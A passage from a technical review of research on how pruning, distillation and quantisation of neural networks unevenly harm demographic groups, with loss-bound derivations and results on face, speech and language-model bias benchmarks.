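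Earlier speech research only partly matches this ranking. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a study in which distillation increased gender bias and reduced age bias, while one form of pruning reduced bias. The Whisper result also shows that the effect of a given sparsity on bias depends on the pruning method. Removing half the weights from the finished Whisper model was enough to double a gap, whereas Iofinova and colleagues removed 90% of a network's weights with hardly any extra bias because their networks kept training as they shrank.

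## Why small and poorly fitted groups lose more

Compression often does the most harm to groups that were scarce in the training data or that the original model already got wrong more often. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, traced both tendencies to the slope and curvature of each group's loss around the original model's weights. Other researchers have since extended the argument to quantisation. The argument gives an upper bound on the harm to each group but does not predict the actual amount. Researchers have also found it hard to separate the effect of a group's size from the difficulty of its examples in experiments.

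### A ceiling on excess loss

Let θ be the original weights and θ̄ the compressed ones, with zeros wherever pruning removed a weight. If J(θ; D_a) is the average loss on the data D_a of group a, the group's excess loss is

R(a) = J(θ̄; D_a) − J(θ; D_a)

Tran and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest difference in R between any two groups.

R(a) depends on the shape of the group's loss near θ, which a gradient and a Hessian describe. The gradient g_a has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the group's loss rises as that weight increases. Its norm, ‖g_a‖, is the slope in the steepest direction. The Hessian H_a is a square table of how each of those slopes changes as each weight changes. Its largest eigenvalue, λ(H_a), is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. Even when the gradient is zero, small changes to the weights can raise the group's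 loss sharply if θ lies at the bottom of a narrow valley.

Compression moves the weights by Δ = θ̄ − θ. A Taylor expansion estimates the loss at the new weights from the slope and curvature at the old ones:

R(a) = g_aᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_aΔ + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

The slope part is largest when Δ points straight up the slope, where it equals ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖. The curvature part is largest when Δ follows the most curved direction. Together these give the bound

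R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ(H_a) × ‖Δ‖² + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

All groups share one set of weights, so the size of the weight change, ‖Δ‖, is the same for every group. The ceilings on their loss increases differ only because the slopes and curvatures of their losses differ. Pruning more weights increases ‖Δ‖ and raises every group's ceiling, but fastest for groups with steep, sharply curved losses.

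### Why a small group can have a steep slope

Training minimises the average loss over all the data. At a minimum, the gradient of that average is zero, but each group's own gradient need not be. Suppose there are only two groups, a majority A with 90% of the data and a minority B with 10%. Then

0.9 g_A + 0.1 g_B = 0, so g_B = −9 g_A

The minority's gradient is nine times as long as the majority's and points the opposite way. A small adjustment that lowers the minority's loss by 9 units per person therefore raises the majority's by 1 unit per person. Since the majority has nine times as many people, the adjustment would not reduce the total loss, which is what training minimizes.

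The table works through the bound for a weight change of length 0.1, ignoring the higher-order terms. The curvatures are invented.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 20 |
| Slope term | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Curvature term | ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 | ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.10 |
| Ceiling on excess loss | 0.04 | 0.28 |

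The minority's ceiling is seven times as high. But the two groups can't both reach their ceilings, because their gradients point in opposite directions. If the weights move in the direction that raises the minority's loss fastest, the slope term adds 0.18 to the minority's loss and subtracts 0.02 from the majority's. Averaged over everyone, these changes cancel exactly. This would explain how compression can hurt a small group while the average score barely changes.

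But moving the weights in the opposite direction would lower the minority's loss by 0.18 and raise the majority's by 0.02, before accounting for curvature. A steep gradient makes a small group more sensitive to compression, but it doesn't determine whether the group's loss rises or falls.

Compression sometimes raises the error rate for one group while lowering it for another. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removing the top two encoder layers from the large Whisper speech model lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. The rate rose by 0.9 percentage points for Black speakers, fell by 2.5 points for Native American speakers, and did not change significantly for any other ethnic group. Removing four layers raised the error rate for every group. The increase was 7.1 points for Black speakers, who started at 27.2%, and 2.6 points for Asian speakers, who started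 at 13.7%. Removing whole layers changes the model too much for a Taylor expansion to be reliable, so these results illustrate the pattern but don't test the mathematics.

### Poor fit and closeness to the decision boundary

Size is only one reason for a steep slope. Tran and colleagues also show that the model's errors on a group limit that group's gradient norm. For a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 otherwise. When "yes" is correct, the magnitude of p − y is 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99 and 0.4, or 40 times as large, for a prediction of 0.6.

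Curvature depends on uncertainty in a similar way. Let z be the raw score that the classifier converts into p. Tran and colleagues' limit on a group's largest eigenvalue is then the group's average of

p(1 − p) × ‖∇z‖² + |p − y| × (curvature of z)

where ∇z is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, the decision boundary at which the predicted answer changes. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. A group with many uncertain predictions can therefore have a much more sharply curved loss than a group that the model classifies with confidence.

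Even without the Taylor expansion, we should expect more flips near the boundary, because a small disturbance can push a probability of 0.52 below 0.5, while a probability of 0.99 would need a much larger one. This agrees with the CelebA experiments, where the predictions that changed under pruning were concentrated among those the original model had made with little confidence.

### Faces by ethnic group

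Tran and colleagues tested their account on UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity, removed its smallest weights to reach a range of sparsities, and averaged the results over ten runs. White faces made up about 42% of the data, Black faces 19%, Asian and Indian faces 15% each, and a category called "Others" 7%.

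Before pruning, the network had high accuracy and a small gradient norm on White faces, but much lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm on the Others group. As sparsity increased, accuracy on White faces held steady and rose at the highest levels, while accuracy on the Others group fell drastically. Accuracy also became more uneven with pruning in a VGG-19 network.

The researchers also changed a group's size directly. UTKFace has similar numbers of male and female faces, and the men's gradient norm was larger. They repeated the male photographs up to 20 times in the training data, and with enough repetition the men's gradient norm fell below the women's. Because the photographs stayed the same, this is stronger evidence for an effect of size than a comparison of different ethnic groups. But the result concerns the gradient, and doesn't show that the larger group lost less accuracy under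 pruning.

The ethnicity results are harder to interpret because the groups are also the labels the network predicts. Accuracy on White faces is the share of White faces that the network labels White. A damaged network that chose "White" whenever it was unsure would gain accuracy on White faces and lose it on others, and accuracy did change in roughly this way. The same network might show a quite different pattern across groups in a task such as recognising smiles.

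One of the paper's own results fits this suspicion. Tran and colleagues also pruned a small ethnicity classifier and compared its accuracy across age groups. With ordinary pruning, the gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller at 90% sparsity (13.4 percentage points) than at 30% (17.9 points), while overall accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%. This is only one small, inaccurate network, but it shows that the pattern by ethnicity does not necessarily apply to other groups.

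### From pruning to rounding

*Understanding the Unfairness in Network Quantization* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same expansion to quantisation, where only the size of the weight change has to be recalculated. Without clipping, rounding moves each weight by at most half the grid step s, so the total change Δ across n weights satisfies ‖Δ‖ ≤ ½√n × s.

Liu and colleagues also replace the Hessian's largest eigenvalue with its trace, Tr(H_a), which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sum is at least as large as the largest one as long as none are negative. (A minimum of the average loss guarantees this for the data as a whole, though not for each group.) The resulting bound is

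R(a) ≤ ½√n × s × ‖g_a‖ + ⅛ n × s² × Tr(H_a) + higher-order terms

The published formula has s² and s⁴ where this one has s and s², because its proof includes the step twice. For steps below 1, that makes the ceiling too low. In the four-weight example at the start of this report, the step was 0.1, so the published formula gives a maximum error of 0.005 per weight, but rounding changed −0.33 to −0.3, an error of 0.03. Correcting the exponents doesn't change the main conclusion, because a group with both a larger gradient and a larger trace still has a higher ceiling.

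The paper also describes the step as inversely proportional to the number of bits b, although its own formula is exponential:

s = w_max / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where w_max is the size of the largest weight. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes the step 258 times larger, and going from 8 to 4 makes it another 18 times larger. Under inverse proportion, each of these changes would only double it. The exponential growth helps explain why face-recognition networks that barely changed at 8 bits were clearly worse at 6.

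The trace also matters for the average loss. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the slope term averages to zero and the expected excess loss is about s² × Tr(H_a)/24. Under these assumptions, a group's typical loss from rounding depends on its curvature, and a steep gradient mainly makes the loss more variable. This would weaken the argument from cancelling gradients when applied to quantisation, even though the worst-case bound includes the gradient.

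### Post-training quantisation against quantisation-aware training

Liu and colleagues quantised only the weights of their networks, to 16, 8 and 4 bits. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the fairness gap, the largest difference in excess loss between any two groups. The table gives the gap multiplied by 100. FER2013, a dataset of facial expressions, has 7,091 training images labelled "happy" and only 431 labelled "disgust". The classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are equal or nearly equal in size.

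| Network and data | PTQ at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | QAT at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, UTKFace | 2.4 / 3.6 / 18.8 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, FER2013 | 2.9 / 6.9 / 13.4 | 3.6 / 9.9 / 44.4 |
| VGG-19, UTKFace | 11.2 / 12.4 / 54.6 | 11.7 / 18.9 / 84.1 |
| VGG-19, FER2013 | 0.6 / 1.5 / 50.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 / 65.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.8 / 1.1 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.4 |

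On the unbalanced data, the gap grew sharply at 4 bits. With 4-bit QAT, ResNet-50's accuracy on the Others category of UTKFace fell from 42% to 7%, while its accuracy on White faces hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST the gap stayed small at every precision.

Rounding a finished network to 16 bits should change its behaviour very little, yet VGG-19 on UTKFace already has a gap of 11.2 after 16-bit PTQ, so something other than rounding probably contributes to the gap. The growth in the gap from 16 bits to 4 is therefore better evidence of the effect of rounding than the gap's absolute size.

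QAT had the larger gap in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. This is surprising, because QAT usually preserves more average accuracy. Liu and colleagues explain it with a second bound, which compares one training step with rounding to the same step without it. This bound adds to the PTQ terms others that include the product of a group's gradient norm and its trace, or the square of the trace. A group with a steep and sharply curved loss therefore has an even higher upper bound under QAT.

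A higher ceiling doesn't mean greater harm, though. Applied to the whole data set as one group, the same two bounds would also give QAT the higher ceiling on average loss, yet QAT usually has the better average accuracy at low precision. The QAT bound covers a single step and leaves out what the network gains by adapting over many steps, so it can't show which method is fairer.

By contrast, Bellam and Kim (2025), in *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*, found that QAT reduced the accuracy gap between ethnic groups on UTKFace compared with PTQ. They used a ResNet-18, kept its first and last layers at 8 bits, and added a technique that stops weights from oscillating between neighbouring grid points during training. They measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups in the quantised model rather than the difference in excess loss. Any of these differences could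 explain the disagreement, so it would be unwise to assume that QAT is always more or less fair than PTQ.

### How rounding weakens the output

Bellam and Kim also traced the effects of PTQ from the weights to the final prediction. Rounding sets the smallest weights to zero, so quantising to few bits partly works like pruning. If the weights are normally distributed and the largest is four standard deviations from the mean, the quantiser in the formula above sets about 1% of them to zero at 8 bits, 22% at 4 bits and 95% at 2 bits.

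The network's logits, its raw scores for the possible classes, also moved closer together as precision fell. Their variance was lowest for Others and highest for White faces. Closer logits make predictions less confident, much as a high temperature does in distillation. At 2 and 3 bits, some photographs produced logits that were all zero.

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the predicted class, because the largest logit remains the largest. But it narrows the gaps between them, so a smaller additional error can change the prediction. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2.0 for one face and by 0.4 for another, and rounding halves these leads to 1.0 and 0.2. If rounding also shifts the scores by 0.3 in the rival's favour, the first face keeps a lead of 0.7, but the second falls 0.1 behind and is misclassified.

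Bellam and Kim measured the angle between each photograph's original and quantised logits, which doesn't change if all the logits shrink by the same factor. The angle was largest for Others and smallest for White faces, so the Others group had both narrower leads and larger shifts in its logits.

Bellam and Kim also found large gradient norms for the smaller groups, but they measured them on test photographs after quantisation. A group with many errors will usually have a large gradient at that point, so the measurement can't show that steep gradients in the original model caused the loss of accuracy.

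### What the bounds leave open

The cancellation argument guarantees that the smaller group has the larger gradient norm only when there are exactly two groups. Tran and colleagues state their result for any two groups in a data set, but their proof assumes that there are no others. Suppose three groups have 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and their gradients lie along a single line with values 0.6, −1.0 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0, as it must be at a minimum, but the smallest group's gradient is zero. UTKFace has five ethnic categories, so the two-group proof doesn't guarantee the steep gradient observed for the Others category.

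Liu and colleagues give a version for any number of groups: a group's gradient norm, weighted by its size, can be at most half the weighted total for all groups. In the three-group example, the weighted total is 0.6, so the gradient norms can be at most 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, from the largest group to the smallest. Small groups can therefore have larger gradients, but do not necessarily have them.

A different problem arises with networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, as large networks often do. If the error on every training example is close to zero, so is every group's gradient, even if the minority's is still nine times the majority's. The uncertainty factor p(1 − p) is also close to zero on such data. But the groups can still differ greatly on new examples, where the gradients don't have to cancel and where the harm matters.

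Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that Tran and colleagues used in their experiments, also disturbs the exact cancellation. With a penalty of strength ε, the weighted group gradients at a minimum add up to −εθ instead of zero. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that setting a weight θ_i to zero then raises the average loss, without the penalty, by about εθ_i² to first order. Removing the smallest weights therefore raises this loss the least, which may be why such a simple pruning rule works so well. But this loss is an average over all the data, and the rule takes no account of which group's loss rises.

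The largest gap between theory and practice is probably the size of the weight change, because a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes and heavy pruning makes large ones. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest half moves the weight vector by 27% of its length, and removing the smallest 90% moves it by 75%. The higher-order terms could then be larger than all the terms in the formula. Engineers also usually train a network further after pruning it, and the bound doesn't cover how much each group recovers.

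### Group size or difficulty

In UTKFace, the smallest group, Others, may also be the hardest to learn. It is a catch-all category, so a network might struggle with it even if the group were larger. Bellam and Kim checked this by discarding photographs of the larger groups until the training set was balanced. The network learned Others more slowly at first. By the end of training, it was equally accurate on every group's training photographs, but it still did poorly on new photographs of Others. They suggest that the variety of skin colours, ages, hair and facial structures in this category makes it harder to generalise from.

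Good and colleagues went further and studied pruning on data sets with classes of equal size, where the cancellation argument gives no reason for any particular class to have a steeper gradient. They trained 30 networks for each combination of data and network design, and removed between 50% and 98% of the weights. For each class they calculated the relative gap

(class accuracy − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy

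Moderate pruning narrowed these gaps, but heavy pruning widened them, so classes that were already below average fell further behind. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation for the harm. Tran and colleagues' ceiling rises steadily with sparsity, which doesn't indicate that moderate pruning might help.

This measure can grow even when the gap in percentage points stays the same. In an example from Good and colleagues, the accuracies of two classes fall from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%. The classes remain 20 points apart, but each one's distance from the average rises from 1/8 to 1/6 of the average. But falling accuracy can't be the only reason for the widening they observed, because removing weights at random also lowers accuracy and it narrowed the relative gaps.

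There is also good evidence that smaller groups lose more accuracy because of their size. Liu and colleagues made an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 by discarding images, which left 5,000 planes and 5,000 cars but only about 312 ships and 312 trucks. The class sizes followed the data set's standard order, regardless of how hard each class was. The four smallest classes had larger gradient norms and traces than the others, and lost accuracy faster as precision fell. This is a better test than comparing UTKFace with balanced CIFAR-10, which differ in much more than balance. It also supports the researchers' attempt to reduce the gap by generating extra images of small groups. But a class with fewer images also has less varied ones, so the experiment can't show whether small classes lose more accuracy because they contribute less to the training loss or because their images represent the class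 poorly.

The effect of class size in Paganini's regression is further evidence that small groups lose more. However, a straight line can only roughly model accuracies, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, and the study did not vary training choices such as the learning rate.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, compared four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Here too, rarer conditions generally tolerated less pruning before their average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks true cases above others, fell by 20%. The strength of this link depended on the method, so rarity alone doesn't determine the damage. The rarest X-ray class also has only 55 test images, and a score based on so few cases is more likely to fall by 20% early by chance.

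### When a starved layer causes the damage

Some uneven harm comes from how engineers divide pruning between layers. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 classes, 33 of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer lowered overall accuracy by 16 percentage points but halved the macro-F1 score, from 0.542 to 0.271. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores with equal weight. The pruning materially damaged performance on 17 of the 34 classes.

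The cause was the network's first layer, which had only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them. As a result, 46% of the layer's 64 filters, the units that pick out patterns in the input, lost every connection to the input. Leaving that layer unpruned while pruning the others to 80% sparsity reduced the loss of macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.013. Ranking all the network's weights together at the same overall sparsity also prevented the collapse. Two other types of network lost at most 0.096 in macro-F1, even with the same number of remaining weights or fewer.

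Tran and colleagues' bound uses only the length of the overall weight change, so it doesn't distinguish the 154 deleted weights that did most of the damage from the rest. A change of the same length in a larger layer might have had almost no effect. This difference between layers could partly explain why pruning each layer separately harmed groups in CelebA more than ranking all the weights together. Biswas points out that large image networks have thousands of weights in their first layer and that the standard pruning software leaves that layer intact, so starvation is a less likely explanation for the ImageNet results.

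Much of the damage could also be repaired without restoring any weights. The network rescales its internal signals using stored averages, and after pruning and further training a few of these averages were wrong by up to 0.8 standard deviations. Biswas recalculated them by running unlabelled training data through the pruned network once, which reduced the loss of macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.039. An engineer who finds that pruning has hurt rare classes can try this repair, and check how many weights each layer has left, before concluding that the classes were too small.

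## Bias in quantised and pruned language models

Researchers can test an image classifier for bias by counting its wrong labels for each group of people, but bias in a language model is harder to score because much of the harm lies in what the model assumes about people when it has no evidence. Many studies therefore use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, give the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If the text doesn't say which of them is the engineer, the question is ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". Choosing the man would follow a stereotype. If the text says the woman is the engineer, "unknown" is wrong.

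Studies have reached different conclusions about whether compression makes language models more biased. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers collect and score the models' answers. Some also comes from compressing models so heavily that they lose general ability and start to guess.

### Answers that flip while the average stays still

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 10 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with 50 quantised versions, made by applying one 8-bit method and four 4-bit methods to each model. They tested every original and quantised model on about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets and paired each original's answers with those of its quantised versions.

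Nine of the datasets are multiple-choice. For these, the researchers did not ask the model to write an answer. They calculated how probable the model found the wording of each option and took the most probable one. If an option has l tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_l, its score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_l)^(1/l)

Taking the root keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they are long. Both models produce an answer to every question, so no pair of answers is missing.

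In some datasets, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even though the average bias score did not change significantly. These invented figures show how that can happen.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Biased answers before | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Flips from biased to unbiased | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Flips from unbiased to biased | 5 | 15 | 20 |
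| Biased answers after | 20 | 40 | 60 |

A fifth of all answers flipped. The total number of biased answers is still 60, but group B now gets twice as many of them as group A.

Hua and colleagues used a permutation test to decide whether an average had really changed. If quantisation made no difference, it would not matter which answer in a pair came from which model. The test therefore swaps the two answers at random within each pair and recalculates the change in the bias score, repeating this 1,000 times. Each time, it also resamples the questions to allow for variation between them. The p-value is the share of these random changes that are at least as large as the observed one.

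Swapping two identical answers changes nothing, so the test result depends only on the flips. In group A, 15 flips went one way and 5 the other, and random swaps would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Across all 200 questions, 20 flips went each way, so the test would detect no change. A non-significant result therefore means that the flips had no clear direction, however many there were.

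In the real data, 17.8% of the changes in average scores were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. After a correction for multiple testing, 11.4% remained significant. Scores were about as likely to improve as to worsen. The 8-bit method significantly changed about 2% of the scores, and the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. The paper's claim that 4-bit models change four to six times as much as 8-bit models is based on these figures, so it refers to average scores and not to individual flips.

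Uncertain answers flipped 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty as

−Σ p_k log p_k / log K

where p_k is the probability of option k and K is the number of options. This is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when it finds all of them equally likely. Above 0.66, between 10% and 20% of answers flipped, while below 0.33 fewer than 2% did in most datasets. The CelebA experiments found the same pattern in pruned image models. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantising it, and more of its answers then flipped, although this training may have changed other things too.

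Larger models were not consistently more stable. Among models of similar size, quantisation significantly changed about 2% of the scores for Qwen 2 7B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B. Quantisation also changed how the models ranked by bias. On one set of conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 moved from fifth least biased to first after 4-bit quantisation. The least biased original model may therefore not be the least biased once quantised.

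The figures for individual groups are easy to misread. Across all models, the share of biased BBQ answers fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. Across the quantised versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The largest changes in the paper are a 14.1% fall for short people, in a version of Qwen 2.5 14B, and an 18.6% rise for men, in a version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The paper's discussion describes these as a range of up to 33 points within one model, although they come from two different models. Chance probably inflates both figures, since they are the largest changes among many combinations of group and model.

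The other four datasets contain written answers, which Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled as biased or unbiased. A graduate student checked 200 of its before-and-after comparisons, and agreed with 88% of those where Llama Guard had found no change but only 64% of those where it had found one. For the comparisons where it had found a change, agreement was between 40% and 55% on two of the three datasets checked.

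The flip rates on those two datasets may not be upper bounds, as Hua and colleagues treat them, because changes that Llama Guard missed could offset its false alarms. If it flagged 21% of pairs and had the overall error rates above, the true share would be about 23% (0.21 × 0.64 + 0.79 × 0.12), so the total could be about right even if many of the flags are wrong. The student's check did not include the dataset behind the 21% figure. The safer result is therefore the 13–14% of answers that flipped on BBQ and a word-association test, neither of which needs a judge.

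### More guessing or more stereotyping

Two common ways of scoring BBQ can give opposite results for the same answers. Let U, S and A be the shares of "unknown", stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. Hua and colleagues use the benchmark's own score:

(1 − U) × (2S/(S + A) − 1)

Because the three shares add up to 1, this simplifies to S − A. A model that guesses at random scores zero, as does one that always answers "unknown". *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) uses S alone. Random guessing scores 33% on that measure, so a model that can no longer recognise unanswerable questions looks much more biased.

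Rath and Maliakkal quantised three models to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits and asked each version 12,148 ambiguous questions five times. From 16 bits to 3, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, which implies that counter-stereotyped answers rose from about 6% to about 13%. The models guessed more often, but the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped shares both rose by almost 7 points, so the difference between them (S − A) hardly changed.

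A model that names one of two people as the thief without evidence can harm that person whether or not the guess fits a stereotype. But the remedy might differ from the one for stereotyping, because the model needs to recover its ability to withhold an answer.

Rath and Maliakkal also counted the questions that never received a stereotyped answer from the original model in five attempts but received at least one after quantisation. The share was 0.1–0.9% at 8 bits, 2.2–5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0–21.1% at 3 bits. This measure can only detect increases in stereotyped answers, because it starts from questions that had none. Among questions that the original model had usually answered with the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 0.958 to 0.706 at 3 bits.

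They argue that the usual quality check, perplexity, would miss these changes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. According to the abstract, it rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the paper's results show rises of 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, it rose by 10% to 83%, which an engineer would probably notice.

The method of collecting answers also matters. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the "unknown" option on BBQ had a probability close to zero. The uncertainty of the answers clustered around 0.63, the value when two of three options are equally likely and the third is impossible (log 2 / log 3). Many of the BBQ flips were therefore switches between two people to whom the model gave about equal probability.

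Rath and Maliakkal instead had the models write the letter of their chosen option, and the unquantised models answered "unknown" about three-quarters of the time. Both studies included Qwen 2.5 7B. For 92% of the questions, it never gave a stereotyped answer in the letter format. The two methods give very different results on ambiguous questions even before quantisation.

A compressed model can also look less biased because it answers "unknown" too often. Paxton and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and quantisation method on both kinds of BBQ question. In 26 of them, the quantised model gave fewer biased answers than the original, but in 20 of those it also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer.

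The clearest case is an 8-bit version of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points, while its overall accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%. But correct uses of "unknown" rose by 11.3 points and wrong uses by 16.0, so correct answers naming a person must have fallen by almost 12. The model had mostly stopped answering, which Rath and Maliakkal could not have detected because they used only questions for which "unknown" was right.

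Paxton and colleagues repeated every test with five wordings of the instructions. The change in biased answers was in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 combinations. If the direction were random, about three would agree by chance, so some effects are real. But for most of these models, a researcher who used one prompt could have reported an increase or a decrease depending on the wording.

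### Pruning, method by method

According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), an earlier study, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), found that pruning can reduce openly toxic output while increasing the harm from stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal's own experiment varied the rule for choosing which weights to delete. They pruned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini to between 10% and 70% sparsity, without retraining, and tested them on the same ambiguous BBQ questions as before.

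Deleting weights at random ruined the models even at low sparsity. By 10–30% sparsity, about a third of the answers were stereotyped, as expected from random guessing. At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose from below 9 to between roughly 98,000 and 48 million.

Magnitude pruning did less damage, but its effect differed between models. At 50% sparsity, Gemma gave about as few stereotyped answers as the unpruned model, even though its perplexity had risen from 8.9 to 54. Phi gave stereotyped answers 32–35% of the time in every category, which again looks like guessing. Mistral's average rate of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 41%.

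Wanda, which considers input strength as well as weight size, kept perplexity lowest at 50% sparsity. Gemma's share of stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5% and Phi's fell slightly, from 14.9% to 14.4%. Mistral's rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, although its perplexity increased only from 4.37 to 4.52. This is the main evidence for Rath and Maliakkal's "Smart Pruning Paradox", the claim that the method that best preserves fluency also increases bias the most.

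At 50% sparsity, the paradox therefore holds for one model out of three. For Phi, Wanda was by far the safest method. The Mistral result is still a serious warning, because a perplexity check would have missed it. The average of 51.9% does not by itself show a lean towards stereotypes, since a model that never answered "unknown" and chose between the two people at random would give 50% stereotyped answers. But the shares for age (61.7%) and socioeconomic status (58.5%) are higher than random choice would produce.

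At 70% sparsity, all three models mostly stopped answering "unknown". The table compares the originals with their Wanda-pruned versions. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped (S) | Counter-stereotyped (A) | S − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.9% → 33.7% | 6.5% → 33.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% | 5.9 → 0.1 |
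| Mistral 7B | 60.5% → 26.5% | 28.2% → 40.5% | 11.3% → 33.0% | 16.9 → 7.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% → 27.0% | 14.9% → 38.1% | 5.3% → 34.9% | 9.6 → 3.2 |

Rath and Maliakkal report that bias increased in every model, by 411% in Gemma, but by the benchmark's own score, S − A, it decreased in every model. Gemma has lost the ability that the test depends on and its answers are almost perfectly random, so neither description of its bias is much use.

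The same problem affects their finding that 48–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at this sparsity. They count a question as biased if at least one of its five answers is stereotyped. A model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions (1 − (2/3)⁵). Rath and Maliakkal compare their figure with the 21% of flips in Hua and colleagues' study to argue that pruning is far riskier than quantisation. But the two studies count different things, and 70% pruning without retraining damages a model much more than the 4-bit methods that Hua and colleagues used.

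Because the zeros were scattered, pruning also did not make the files smaller or the models faster in these tests.

### Token probabilities and written answers

Some bias tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model that prefers the stereotyped sentence half of the time scores 50 and counts as neutral. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* that such tests can make a model damaged by quantisation look fairer.

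They tested four models with seven quantisation settings. The table shows the results for the strongest weight quantisation, 3-bit AWQ, which gives extra protection to weights that multiply large activations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and RedditBias is one of the sentence-pair tests.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | RedditBias (50 is neutral) | BBQ bias score (0 is neutral) |
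|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% → 42.6% | 73.4 → 66.7 | 3.8 → 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.7% → 74.6% | 74.8 → 73.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning version | 70.4% → 60.7% | 72.2 → 61.7 | 4.8 → 5.9 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning version | 86.0% → 83.5% | 76.9 → 74.1 | 2.6 → 4.3 |

On RedditBias, every model moved towards neutral. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantisation made both kinds of sentence less probable, so the models had become less certain about language in general. On BBQ, where the models generate an answer, three of the four became more biased. Llama's score rose to 13.0, which guessing can't explain, because random answers would have pulled the score towards zero. This rise is stronger evidence of extra stereotyping than a rise in S alone, though Llama also lost a third of its accuracy on MMLU.

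The evidence on unfair decisions is weaker. One test measured the demographic parity difference between men and women in the models' predictions of people's incomes. For Llama, the difference was 6.1 points before compression, 13.8 after 8-bit quantisation with GPTQ and 0.2 after 4-bit quantisation with the same method. Halving the precision again is unlikely to have removed the bias. The test has only 200 prompts, so much of this variation may be noise.

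Quantisation also reduced toxic language. On prompts about different social groups, 3-bit AWQ reduced the share of Llama's continuations that were toxic from 88.9% to 52.4%. But stronger quantisation tended to produce fewer useful answers, so lower toxicity may reflect less coherent writing rather than better behaviour.

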